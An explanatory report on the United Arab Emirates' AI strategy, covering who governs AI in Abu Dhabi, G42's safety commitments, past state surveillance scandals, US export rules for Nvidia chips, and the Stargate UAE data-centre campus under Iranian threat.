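# The United Arab Emirates and AI: State Strategy, American Chips and Armed Drones

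## Who decides on AI in the UAE, and under what rules

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven emirates on the Persian Gulf, each with its own hereditary ruler. Since 2017 its leaders have tried to make it a major builder and user of artificial intelligence, drawing on oil money, state companies, American chips and their own language models. The UAE also makes armed drones and denies accusations that it has supplied them to wars abroad.

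The way the UAE decides on AI follows from its federal division of power. Under the constitution, each emirate owns its natural resources, and Abu Dhabi has well over 90% of the oil. By custom the ruler of Abu Dhabi, now Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is president, and the ruler of Dubai, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, is vice-president and prime minister. Dubai's economy depends mostly on trade, finance and tourism, and the emirate makes many of its own rules. The Federal National Council, the closest body to a parliament, can only advise, and the rulers appoint half its members. In practice the federal cabinet publishes national AI strategy, while Abu Dhabi owns the AI companies and pays for most of what they build.

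### The AI minister and the 2031 strategy

On 19 October 2017, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announced a new cabinet that included Omar Sultan Al Olama, then 27, as the world's first minister for AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Minister for AI appointed in the UAE*. The government had launched its first AI strategy the same month. Al Olama's title expanded in July 2020 to include the digital economy and remote work, and in 2023 he also became head of the prime minister's office, according to the UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*. Most of his other posts are in Dubai, where he runs the crown prince's office and chairs the chamber of digital economy.

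The minister's formal role is closer to coordinator than regulator. Under the government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, his office brokers partnerships, helps other ministries adopt AI and trains officials. A separate UAE AI and Blockchain Council oversees the strategy across the emirates, and federal and local bodies carry it out. These functions don't allow the minister to license a model or direct Abu Dhabi's funds.

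In his foreword to the strategy, Al Olama puts building ahead of rule-making. He writes that preparedness takes more than legislation that responds to change, and that it means "proactively changing the world first". In interviews he has compared hasty AI regulation to the Ottoman restrictions on the printing press, which he says protected calligraphers and set the region back for centuries. He does not oppose all rules. The strategy proposes to derive them from government pilots, and it backs an intergovernmental panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change, that could give future regulation a firmer base. It concentrates on practical risks, namely cyberattacks on an economy that depends on software and the effect of automation on jobs. It cites an estimate that automation could affect almost 300,000 administrative and government jobs, some 125,000 of them held by Emiratis, in a country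 where about 70 percent of working citizens are on the public payroll.

The cabinet approved the strategy in April 2019. Its eight objectives cover the country's reputation, priority sectors, start-ups, public services, skills, research, data and governance. The priority sectors are energy, logistics, tourism, healthcare and cybersecurity. Under the strategy's training targets, a third of science and engineering graduates, about 2,000 students, were to receive AI training each year, and so was every senior government leader.

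The best-known number in the strategy is AED 335 billion (about $91 billion) of extra output. The government's analysts assumed that every industry would automate as far as the technology of the time allowed, then added up the gains, which came to 26 percent of output. The number is therefore an upper limit for 2018-era automation and a weak guide to what AI will contribute by 2031. A consultancy produced a similar estimate of AED 353 billion by 2030, but it used a different method, and the strategy describes the similarity as almost a coincidence.

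Sources differ on a second target, for AI's share of the economy. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that senior strategists want AI to supply 20 percent of non-oil GDP by 2031. The think tank's researchers visited the UAE in late 2024 on a trip that the country's embassy helped to arrange. Rasheed's *UAE puts AI at the core of future economy* gives the target as 20 percent of GDP, which is a larger amount because it includes the oil sector. Both targets depend heavily on what statisticians count as AI. There is better published evidence of progress in AI use. Microsoft, a shareholder in G42, estimated that 64 percent of working-age people in the UAE were using AI at the end of 2025, the highest share of any country, but this is weak evidence of how much the country produces.

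The UAE seeks AI skills through immigration and schooling. It offers ten-year "golden" visas to specialists, including AI researchers, and its public schools have taught AI from kindergarten to the final grade since the 2025–26 school year.

### Abu Dhabi's council and its companies

Abu Dhabi makes the expensive decisions about AI in the UAE. In January 2024 Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, acting as ruler of the emirate, issued a law creating the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. Its job is to develop and carry out policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *UAE President issues law establishing Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*. Sheikh Mohamed appointed his brother Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, as chairman and his son Sheikh Khaled, the crown prince of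 Abu Dhabi, as vice-chairman.

Seven weeks later, on 11 March 2024, the council announced MGX, a company to invest in AI. Its founding partners were Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, and G42, the emirate's main AI company (UAE Embassy, *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). CSIS expected MGX to reach $100 billion in assets. No elected body had to vote on the council, MGX or its funding.

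The president changed the council's membership on 12 February 2025. Economy Middle East's *UAE President issues resolution reconstituting Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* lists the heads of Mubadala and the state oil company as members, so people who set AI policy also control much of the capital for it. Peng Xiao, the chief executive of G42, the emirate's dominant AI company, is also a member. Because the council's remit includes regulation, he helps write the rules for his own market.

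Abu Dhabi set up a separate body, the Advanced Technology Research Council, in 2020 to fund and direct government research. It oversees the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the laboratory that makes the Falcon language models. Faisal Al Bannai, the research council's secretary general, is also a member of the AI council. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which Abu Dhabi founded in 2019, trains researchers and also builds models. The head of Mubadala chairs its board of trustees. G42, founded in 2018, is a company with outside shareholders, including Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in April 2024.

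The arrangement lets the same small group of officials be a foreign company's customer, supplier and shareholder at once. Lee reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (November 2026) that OpenAI had signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, sovereign investors and energy companies. Regional funds were also reportedly discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20–30 billion.

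### Sheikh Tahnoon's posts

Sheikh Tahnoon became deputy national security adviser in 2013 and later national security adviser, according to Gulf News. He has been a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi since 2023. He also sits on the Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs, which oversees the emirate's main sovereign funds and its oil company.

In March 2023 he became chairman of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), then worth about $790 billion, Economy Middle East reported. He still chaired its board in May 2026. Until recently he also chaired ADQ, a state holding company, and led its board meeting on 19 December 2025. Not long afterwards, the Supreme Council moved ADQ's $263 billion in assets into a newer fund, L'imad, according to The Circuit's *L’Imad takes over ADQ in shake-up of Abu Dhabi wealth funds*. The crown prince, Sheikh Khaled, chairs L'imad.

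In AI, Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs the council, G42 and MGX. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan* lists board meetings he has led at both companies, including MGX's first of 2026.

Sheikh Tahnoon also heads Royal Group, a private conglomerate, and chairs First Abu Dhabi Bank and International Holding Company, a large listed investor. The Circuit's *ADQ chief Mohamed Alsuwaidi steps down to steer Lunate* reports that he also controls Chimera Investment, the parent of the asset manager Lunate. ADQ's chief executive moved to Lunate when ADQ's assets went to the crown prince's fund.

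A large data centre with imported chips requires a policy, capital, a company to build it and assurances that satisfy Washington that the chips are secure. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs the council that sets the policy, an investment company that can provide the capital and the company that builds the site. He is also the official responsible for national security. A foreign executive can therefore settle most of a deal with him.

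Admirers of the system see this concentration of power as a strength. CSIS found the UAE unusually serious about AI, with broad support at the top, and listed fast construction among its attractions for American companies. The government argues in its 2031 strategy that a strong state and a state-owned commercial sector make the country a good place to test products and rules together. Concentrated power also makes it easier to sustain a risky long-term investment. One foreign official told CSIS that Sheikh Tahnoon believes AI will soon be able to do any human job. Tahnoon has not said this publicly, but if the account is accurate, it would help explain the scale of the spending.

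Almost nobody outside the ruling family can stop a bad decision, or find out about one. The UAE bans political parties, its press does not investigate the rulers, and the Federal National Council cannot block a budget. No domestic institution can examine the conflict of interest when G42 promises Washington that it will keep China away from American chips, or when an investor tied to Sheikh Tahnoon buys into World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company. American regulators and G42's foreign shareholders can set conditions, but only on matters that concern them.

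His power has a limit within the family. The president appoints him, and the transfer of ADQ shows that the Supreme Council can take a very large fund away from him. This is a real check, but the family exercises it in private and oversees it itself.

### Which rules bind

The UAE had no general AI statute at the end of 2025. The most important law for AI is the federal data protection law, Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021, in force since 2 January 2022. It requires consent or another listed ground for using personal data, and it gives people a right to object to automated decisions that seriously affect them. Its wide exemptions cover government data, government bodies that handle personal data, and data held by security and judicial authorities. The law left much of the detail to executive regulations, which the government had still not issued in mid-2025.

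The most specific binding rule on AI applies only in the Dubai International Financial Centre, a financial free zone with its own civil and commercial law. In September 2023 the centre added Regulation 10 to its data protection rules, which covers systems that process personal data fully or partly autonomously. Companies in the centre, unlike those elsewhere in Dubai, must tell people when they use such a system and explain its purpose. High-risk uses bring extra duties, including appointing an officer to supervise the system.

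Most of the UAE's other AI rules are advisory. Al Olama's office launched a national AI charter in 2024, which Fast Company Middle East's *UAE launches AI charter to lead in artificial intelligence by 2031* describes as focused on safety, privacy and the adoption of advanced models. The charter's twelve principles include human oversight and avoiding bias, but it carries no penalties. The UAE's AI ethics guidelines are also advisory and carry no penalties.

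The government has moved faster to use AI in lawmaking than to regulate AI. In April 2025 the cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to connect federal and local legislation with court rulings and public-service data, so that AI can track the effects of laws and propose amendments. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid expected this to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 percent. Two months later he announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. Officials still approve the laws, but because the legislature cannot reject a bill, fewer people can stop an error in an AI-written draft.

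### What G42 has promised

The UAE relies on voluntary promises to address the dangers of the most capable AI models. It signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which governments recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, and the ministerial statement at the Seoul summit of May 2024. G42 and TII are both listed in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sets out the commitments companies made at Seoul. Each signatory promised to publish a framework for handling severe risks.

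G42 developed its framework with two safety organisations, SaferAI and METR, and published it on 6 February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes it at length alongside the policies of eleven other companies. TII is not among the twelve, although the list is not exhaustive.

G42's framework has two thresholds. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could enable someone with only introductory knowledge of biology to develop a biological weapon, or help design new and much more damaging ones. It crosses the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks that cause critical damage. METR notes that many other developers also track whether a model could automate AI research, which G42 does not do. G42 calls autonomous operation and manipulation potential future additions, but its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) says the framework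 already has thresholds for autonomous decision-making.

Testing begins with standard benchmarks. If a G42 model scores below an outside model that evaluators have already found safely under a threshold, G42 presumes its own model is under it too. Otherwise it runs deeper tests, possibly in Arabic or Hindi, using fine-tuning and tools to bring out what the model can do. The shortcut is sensible for a company behind the frontier, but in many cases G42 would never run the deeper tests.

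The thresholds come with two sets of safeguards, one against misuse by customers and the other against theft of the model, each with four levels. The highest level of misuse safeguards should withstand state-backed attempts. If G42 cannot reach the level of misuse protection a model needs, it must restrict the model's release, and if it cannot reach the required level of security, it must pause further development. These commitments are firm on paper, about as firm as those of several American companies.

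Enforcement is the weak part of the framework. The governance board that oversees it consists of four G42 officers: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. They refer serious breaches to the company's executive committee, which also approves changes to the framework. G42 promised a yearly outside review. In October 2025 it still described external audits as a future step, but the framework had been published only eight months earlier, so the promise was not necessarily broken. No UAE law obliges the company to commission an audit or publish the result.

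### DarkMatter, Project Raven and ToTok

The lack of outside control matters more because of how Emirati security agencies have used technology. In January 2019 Reuters described Project Raven, a hacking operation in Abu Dhabi staffed partly by former American intelligence officers. An American contractor ran it at first, and in 2016 it moved to DarkMatter, an Emirati cybersecurity firm that Al Bannai had founded. According to Reuters, its targets included foreign officials, journalists and the Emirati human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor, whom a court later sentenced to ten years in prison.

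American court papers later confirmed the core of this. In September 2021 three former US intelligence and military personnel, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, reached an agreement with the Justice Department to avoid prosecution. They accepted that they had provided hacking services to the UAE government without a US licence, and agreed to pay $1.685 million between them. The papers describe "zero-click" tools, which break into a phone without its owner doing anything, but do not name the company, which Reuters identified as DarkMatter. Al Bannai had told the Associated Press in 2018 that DarkMatter did no hacking.

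The evidence on ToTok is thinner. In December 2019 the New York Times, citing American officials familiar with a classified assessment, reported that the UAE government was using the popular messaging app to follow its users' conversations and movements. A security researcher who examined the app for the newspaper found no hidden exploit and said it collected data that users had agreed to share. Apple and Google removed it from their stores. Giacomo Ziani, one of its creators, denied that it was a spying tool and said he knew of no link to Emirati intelligence. The UAE's telecoms regulator said the country's laws forbid unlawful interception. However, the Associated Press found company records that listed G42 as ToTok's only shareholder.

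DarkMatter dissolved after the scandal, and G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it, according to CSIS. Peng Xiao ran Pegasus, DarkMatter's data-analysis business, before he took over G42. He and Al Bannai, who chairs the state arms maker EDGE Group, now sit on the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy.

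## How the UAE obtains American AI chips

### Why the chips need permission

The UAE makes no advanced AI chips and buys them from American designers, mainly Nvidia. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, but US export law also covers goods that foreign factories produce with American technology. A seller therefore needs clearance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency of the US Commerce Department.

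BIS sorts countries into groups. China is in D:5, the group for countries under an American arms embargo. Until July 2026 the UAE was in D:4, a group for countries that raise concerns about missile technology. In October 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement for AI chips to most D:4 countries, and Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) notes that the requirement applied to the UAE because it was in that group.

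American officials worry mainly about diversion to China, which could happen in two ways. A buyer could order servers for a data centre in Abu Dhabi, sell them to a trader and have them shipped on under false papers. Inspectors have a fair chance of catching this, because servers are bulky and carry serial numbers. Alternatively, the operator could keep the chips in place and rent them to a Chinese company, which would send in its data over the internet, train a model and download the result. Inspectors could not detect this by counting servers, because none would be missing.

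For years, US export rules covered only the shipping of chips. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS changed this in November 2026.

### Huawei out, Microsoft in

G42's ties to China were the first obstacle. The company used equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecoms and chip maker under US sanctions, and had invested in Chinese technology firms. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had warned that American technology could reach China through G42.

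The warnings also concerned Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, who was born in China, studied in the United States and later gave up his American citizenship for Emirati citizenship. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House of Representatives' committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42. In his letter, he alleged that Xiao was linked to a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that supported China's military. G42 denied the connection. Xiao's biography is not proof of wrongdoing by itself, and the company's dependence on Huawei was a stronger reason for concern.

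G42 gave up the Chinese equipment. Xiao told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company could not work with both sides. Microsoft invested its $1.5 billion four months later, after G42 had removed Huawei's hardware and moved work onto Microsoft's cloud, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Microsoft also received a seat on G42's board and the right to audit how G42 used Microsoft's technology.

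The American and Emirati governments backed the deal with an agreement that Microsoft called the first of its kind. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters that if G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. This gives the promises some force in a neutral forum, but Microsoft would have to bring the claim, and as G42's shareholder and supplier it has its own reasons to avoid a public dispute.

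The investment has no end date, but it gave G42 no standing right to import chips, and sellers still needed a licence.

### The 2025 framework and the first licences

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and the UAE announced a framework for cooperation on AI and plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least until 2027. About a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the country.

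In return, the UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones and to guard against diversion of the chips. It also agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. It had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy over ten years. The 500,000 figure was a ceiling, and exporters still needed licences.

The licences came slowly, and American companies received them first. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies' projects in the UAE, and none for G42. In November the department cleared G42 to buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's leading chip, subject to security and reporting conditions. That was about a third of the share G42 could reportedly expect each year. According to TNW, Xiao said in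 January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring 200 megawatts of the campus into operation.

### The rule of July 2026

BIS replaced much of this case-by-case licensing with a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, moves the UAE from group D:4 to group A:5, which includes India, South Korea and many European countries. BIS cited the UAE's investments in the United States and its controls on sensitive trade, and said the country had "played a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American-Israeli campaign against Iran that began in February. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also linked the decision to the UAE's growing role in Washington's Iran strategy. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoon had approached the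 White House directly after the war began.

Some coverage gave the impression that the UAE could now buy whatever it liked. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrects this, explaining that the rule widens the exceptions to licensing without abolishing the licences. For AI chips BIS went further and kept the licence requirement for the UAE specifically, even though countries in A:5 normally escape it. It then exempted a list of buyers:

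| Exempt buyer | Expiry of the exemption |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | None set |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | None set |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud and computing arm | 6 April 2027 |

A shipment qualifies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list, so G42 can't hand its chips to an unlisted Emirati company without a licence. The exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or government contractors, which matters because the state owns so much of the UAE's economy.

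BIS gave MGX something weaker, a statement that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving the company. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that this statement appears only in the rule's introduction, so each transaction still needs its own review.

The same introduction contains the condition that has caused G42 the most trouble. If G42 and Core42 fail to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they must apply for fresh approval. The legally operative part of the rule is stricter. It says the exemption expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so even a restructured G42 would be wise to get a decision in writing. The commerce secretary is supposed to consult the secretary of state and the national security adviser and decide within 30 days.

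### Would G42 become American?

Morgan Lewis notes that BIS has not defined what it means to become a US company. It could mean being registered in the United States, having headquarters there, or being majority-owned by Americans. G42 already has two American shareholders, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, but evidently that does not make it a US company.

In mid-July, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. By September, Bloomberg was reporting exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. According to TNW's account of that report, G42 was also considering a new entity in the United States and had made no final decision. G42 declined to comment on confidential discussions.

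How much control Abu Dhabi would keep depends on which of these two routes BIS would accept. A majority sale would take control of G42 away from its present owners, including Mubadala, and presumably weaken Sheikh Tahnoon's position. A new American entity might meet the condition while leaving most of the real decisions in Abu Dhabi.

TNW argues that no operator can finance a multi-gigawatt project on permission it must keep earning. This fairly describes the lenders' problem, but the deadline is less strict than it seems. G42 can ask for renewal or go back to ordinary licences, and the expiry applies only to new deliveries, so chips already installed would stay.

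### The rule of November 2026 on rented computing

On 19 November 2026 BIS closed much of the gap for rented chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country. The rule also covers a data centre that begins serving such customers after its chips have arrived. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

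The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), operators must add together sites that share work as a single system. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators.

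The November restriction applies in the UAE despite BIS's exemptions, because BIS had stated in July that these did not override controls on particular uses and users. G42, the eight American companies and the Emirati government can therefore import chips without a licence for their own work, but not to rent large amounts of computing power to a Chinese customer. Any operator that was already doing so has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legality of such earlier arrangements open to challenge.

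BIS also added licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. These do not apply to the UAE, but the same rule abolished a worldwide licence requirement, never generally enforced, that BIS had relied on in July to control exports of the most powerful chips to the UAE. BIS describes the new licences as additional to its current requirements, which suggests that it intends to keep requiring licences for those exports, though the legal basis is now harder to follow. BIS also threatened to downgrade countries that tolerate evasion, so the UAE could lose the status it won in July.

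### What the monitoring can see

G42's main safeguard is its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of controls for data centres that hold restricted American chips. G42 screens the staff who will work with the equipment, restricts who may enter the site and who may log in to the machines, and keeps logs so that an auditor can check who did what. G42 sees these records first. American officials rely on the reports that G42 must make under its export approvals and on their own checks, for which BIS keeps an export-control officer in the UAE.

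Morgan Lewis writes that Emirati companies have already developed such frameworks to meet the security conditions of earlier American approvals, and expects Washington to measure other companies in the region against them. G42 calls the second layer a "common operating picture", a military term for a single display that several commands share.

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic growth, energy and environment, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build a display for American policymakers. It would let them confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of export rules. Helberg called it "unprecedented" and suggested that it might spread to the other members of Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on technology supply chains. He did not explain how it would work. It would have to show at least which customers were using the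 chips and how heavily, but an agreement to build it is weaker evidence of compliance than a working display would be.

Even a good version would miss some things, most obviously a customer's hidden owner. A log can record that a company registered in Singapore rented 2,000 chips for a month, but finding out that a Chinese firm controls the company takes an investigation of its ownership. The November rule requires data centres to check ownership, and how well they do it will matter more than the display.

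A customer that passes every check could also train a model in Abu Dhabi and send the file to China, without any chip moving or any Chinese user logging in. BIS's November rule removed the export category that had covered such files. Helberg spoke only of clusters that G42 owns, but Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, can also import chips without a licence, and their exemption has no expiry date.

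### The argument over diversion

Supporters of the exports argue that the UAE will build data centres in any case and that the United States should want them to run on American chips. A country that depends on Nvidia's hardware and Microsoft's cloud needs American companies for each new generation of technology, which gives Washington leverage over it. Supporters also argue that refusing to export would hand the market to Huawei. G42's history supports part of this argument, since the company gave up Huawei to get American technology.

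Emirati officials and executives say their safeguards are real. Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, said the July rule would strengthen AI security and dismissed some of the criticism as inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Thani Al Zeyoudi, the UAE's foreign trade minister, has rejected the argument that exports to the Gulf open a route to China.

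The claim about Huawei is the weakest part of the case. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most would stay in China, so Huawei could not have come close to supplying the 500,000 chips a year discussed for the UAE. The argument becomes stronger if Chinese production grows, and that possibility is a reason to secure the UAE as a customer early.

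Critics mainly fear that the computing power will end up serving Beijing. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, describes their worry that G42 could rent it out. This was a serious objection when the July rule appeared, because American law did not clearly prohibit such rentals. The November rule addresses much of this objection, provided that BIS can identify the customers.

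Another objection is that computing power contributes to economic and military strength, and American companies might have built every large Abu Dhabi cluster at home. This would hold even if no chip or model ever reached China. The clusters also operate under the laws of an autocracy and within reach of Iran, which has threatened the Stargate site. The UAE's promise to finance matching data centres in the United States is meant to meet this objection, but it does so only if there are enough chips and electricity for both. Otherwise, the two countries compete for the same supply.

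No American agency has publicly shown that G42 diverted a controlled AI chip to China. Helberg told Congress that officials had examined the company thoroughly and that, to the best of his knowledge, it had cut its Chinese ties. The public case against G42 rests on its past partners, leaked intelligence concerns and Gallagher's allegations. These are enough to justify close monitoring but fall well short of proof. However, diversion by remote access would leave few traces that outsiders could find.

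### World Liberty Financial

A separate dispute concerns money that the Trump family's World Liberty Financial took from two investors connected to Sheikh Tahnoon while his companies were seeking chips.

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that a company linked to him had agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million, four days before Trump's inauguration. MGX then used World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, to make its $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, CNBC, 2026). A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. The issuer holds the dollars and keeps the interest, so at 4 percent it would earn about $80 million a year on $2 billion of tokens until the holder cashed them in.

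| Date | World Liberty | American chip decisions |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agrees to buy 49% | |
| May 2025 | World Liberty announces the use of USD1 in MGX's Binance deal | Framework for up to 500,000 chips a year |
| October 2025 | | Licences for American companies in the UAE |
| November 2025 | | Approval for G42 |
| July 2026 | | Exemption for G42 and Core42, favourable review for MGX |

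Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, has called the purchase of the stake corruption. After the July rule, she demanded that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, testify about the decision and its risks to national security. Democrats had also raised the purchase at the February hearing. Helberg replied that they were assuming the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had. He said this was untrue because the United States wants to export AI chips. The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

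The order of events does not show that there was an exchange. Some evidence also supports Helberg's view. On the day it approved G42's chips, the Commerce Department approved the same number for Humain, a Saudi state company with no known stake in World Liberty. The July rule is harder to explain by general policy, because it singles out one country and names MGX. The war with Iran could also explain that favour, but no public document or testimony shows how much weight officials gave to either explanation.

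## What is being built: data centres and language models

### The campus and its partners

The UAE wants the American chips chiefly for the UAE-US AI Campus, a group of data centres that it plans to build on 10 square miles in Abu Dhabi. Engineers measure data centres by power capacity, because power limits how many chips can run. The whole campus would draw 5 gigawatts (GW). Its first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, which begins with two buildings of 100 megawatts (MW) each.

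The National's *How Stargate UAE outsizes the world's largest data centres* (2025) compares 1 GW with the electricity use of a city the size of San Francisco. Khazna, the G42 company building the site, had nearly 450 MW across all its data centres at the time, so the first two buildings would increase its capacity by almost half.

G42 leads the project, but OpenAI and Oracle will operate Stargate UAE, according to the official launch statement, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025). Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, and Cisco supplies the networking and security. The statement names SoftBank as a partner but doesn't specify its role or identify the owner of the chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres, judges in *OpenAI Stargate UAE* that G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

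Computing power on the rest of the campus is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), so Emirati companies have no automatic claim to it. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Google. G42 said in 2025 that it was discussing the other 4 GW with them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. The commercial case depends on customers abroad, and nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 km of the UAE.

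Microsoft has a 200 MW expansion under way with Khazna, part of a $15.2 billion commitment to the UAE that Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026) describes. This expansion is separate from Stargate UAE, whose first stage is also 200 MW.

### How many chips 200 megawatts can run

A rack of 72 GB300 chips draws roughly 130 to 140 kilowatts (kW), including its ordinary processors and internal networking. That is a little under 2 kW per chip. Cooling and losses in power conversion bring the total to about 2 kW or slightly more. At 2 kW per chip:

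200,000 kW ÷ 2 kW = 100,000 chips

This matches the estimate of 100,000 Nvidia chips for the first phase in a Reuters report carried by Gulf Today (2025). If cooling in the Gulf climate raised the power needed per chip to 2.3 kW, the number of chips would fall to about 87,000. The National is inconsistent, allowing 1 kW per chip when it describes 1 GW and 2 kW when it describes the full campus. The 2 kW figure is closer to what the hardware needs.

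The 35,000 chips that Washington approved for G42 in November 2025 would need about 70 MW, roughly a third of the first phase's capacity. The July 2026 licensing exemptions cover the rest. Even the 35,000 would be a large increase. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, said the UAE had only a "couple of thousand" chips at the end of 2025 (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*).

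### Whether the first phase is running

By early December 2026, no one had publicly confirmed that the first 200 MW was running. The partners had promised it for 2026, and Al Mubarak had narrowed that to the third quarter. In May the UAE's embassy in Washington said the first chips had arrived and the 200 MW would come online "very soon" (quoted in Mujtaba, *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*). A month later the target was the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

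Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction on 18 November 2026, with no computing power in operation. But its latest satellite image was a year old, so the listing is weak evidence of the buildings' state. Epoch AI forecasts that both buildings will operate from December 2026, based partly on a similar Khazna site in Ajman that ran more than a year late. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* promises 500 MW in 2026, which conflicts with every other account and looks like a mistake.

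Khazna's chief executive gave a target of about October 2028 for the full gigawatt, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). Epoch AI's median estimate is January 2028, but it is based on the pace of construction before the war. Cost estimates have risen from a reported $20 billion in May 2025 to $30 billion in a Reuters report of September 2026. Epoch AI puts the capital cost at nearly $38 billion.

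### The Iran war and the redesign

In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a drone that landed near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones", separate sites that back one another up if one has a fire or loses power. The attack disabled two of the three zones in the UAE. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the usual recovery plans failed as a result, and that customers could rely only on backups they had arranged themselves in another region. Amazon's services in the Gulf were still disrupted in September.

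Iran then threatened the campus itself. The Revolutionary Guard, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, named 18 technology companies as "legitimate targets", including G42, Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). On 3 April Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari released a video containing satellite images of the Stargate site. The Next Web (2026) reported that Iran said it would strike if the United States carried out its threatened attacks on Iranian civilian infrastructure.

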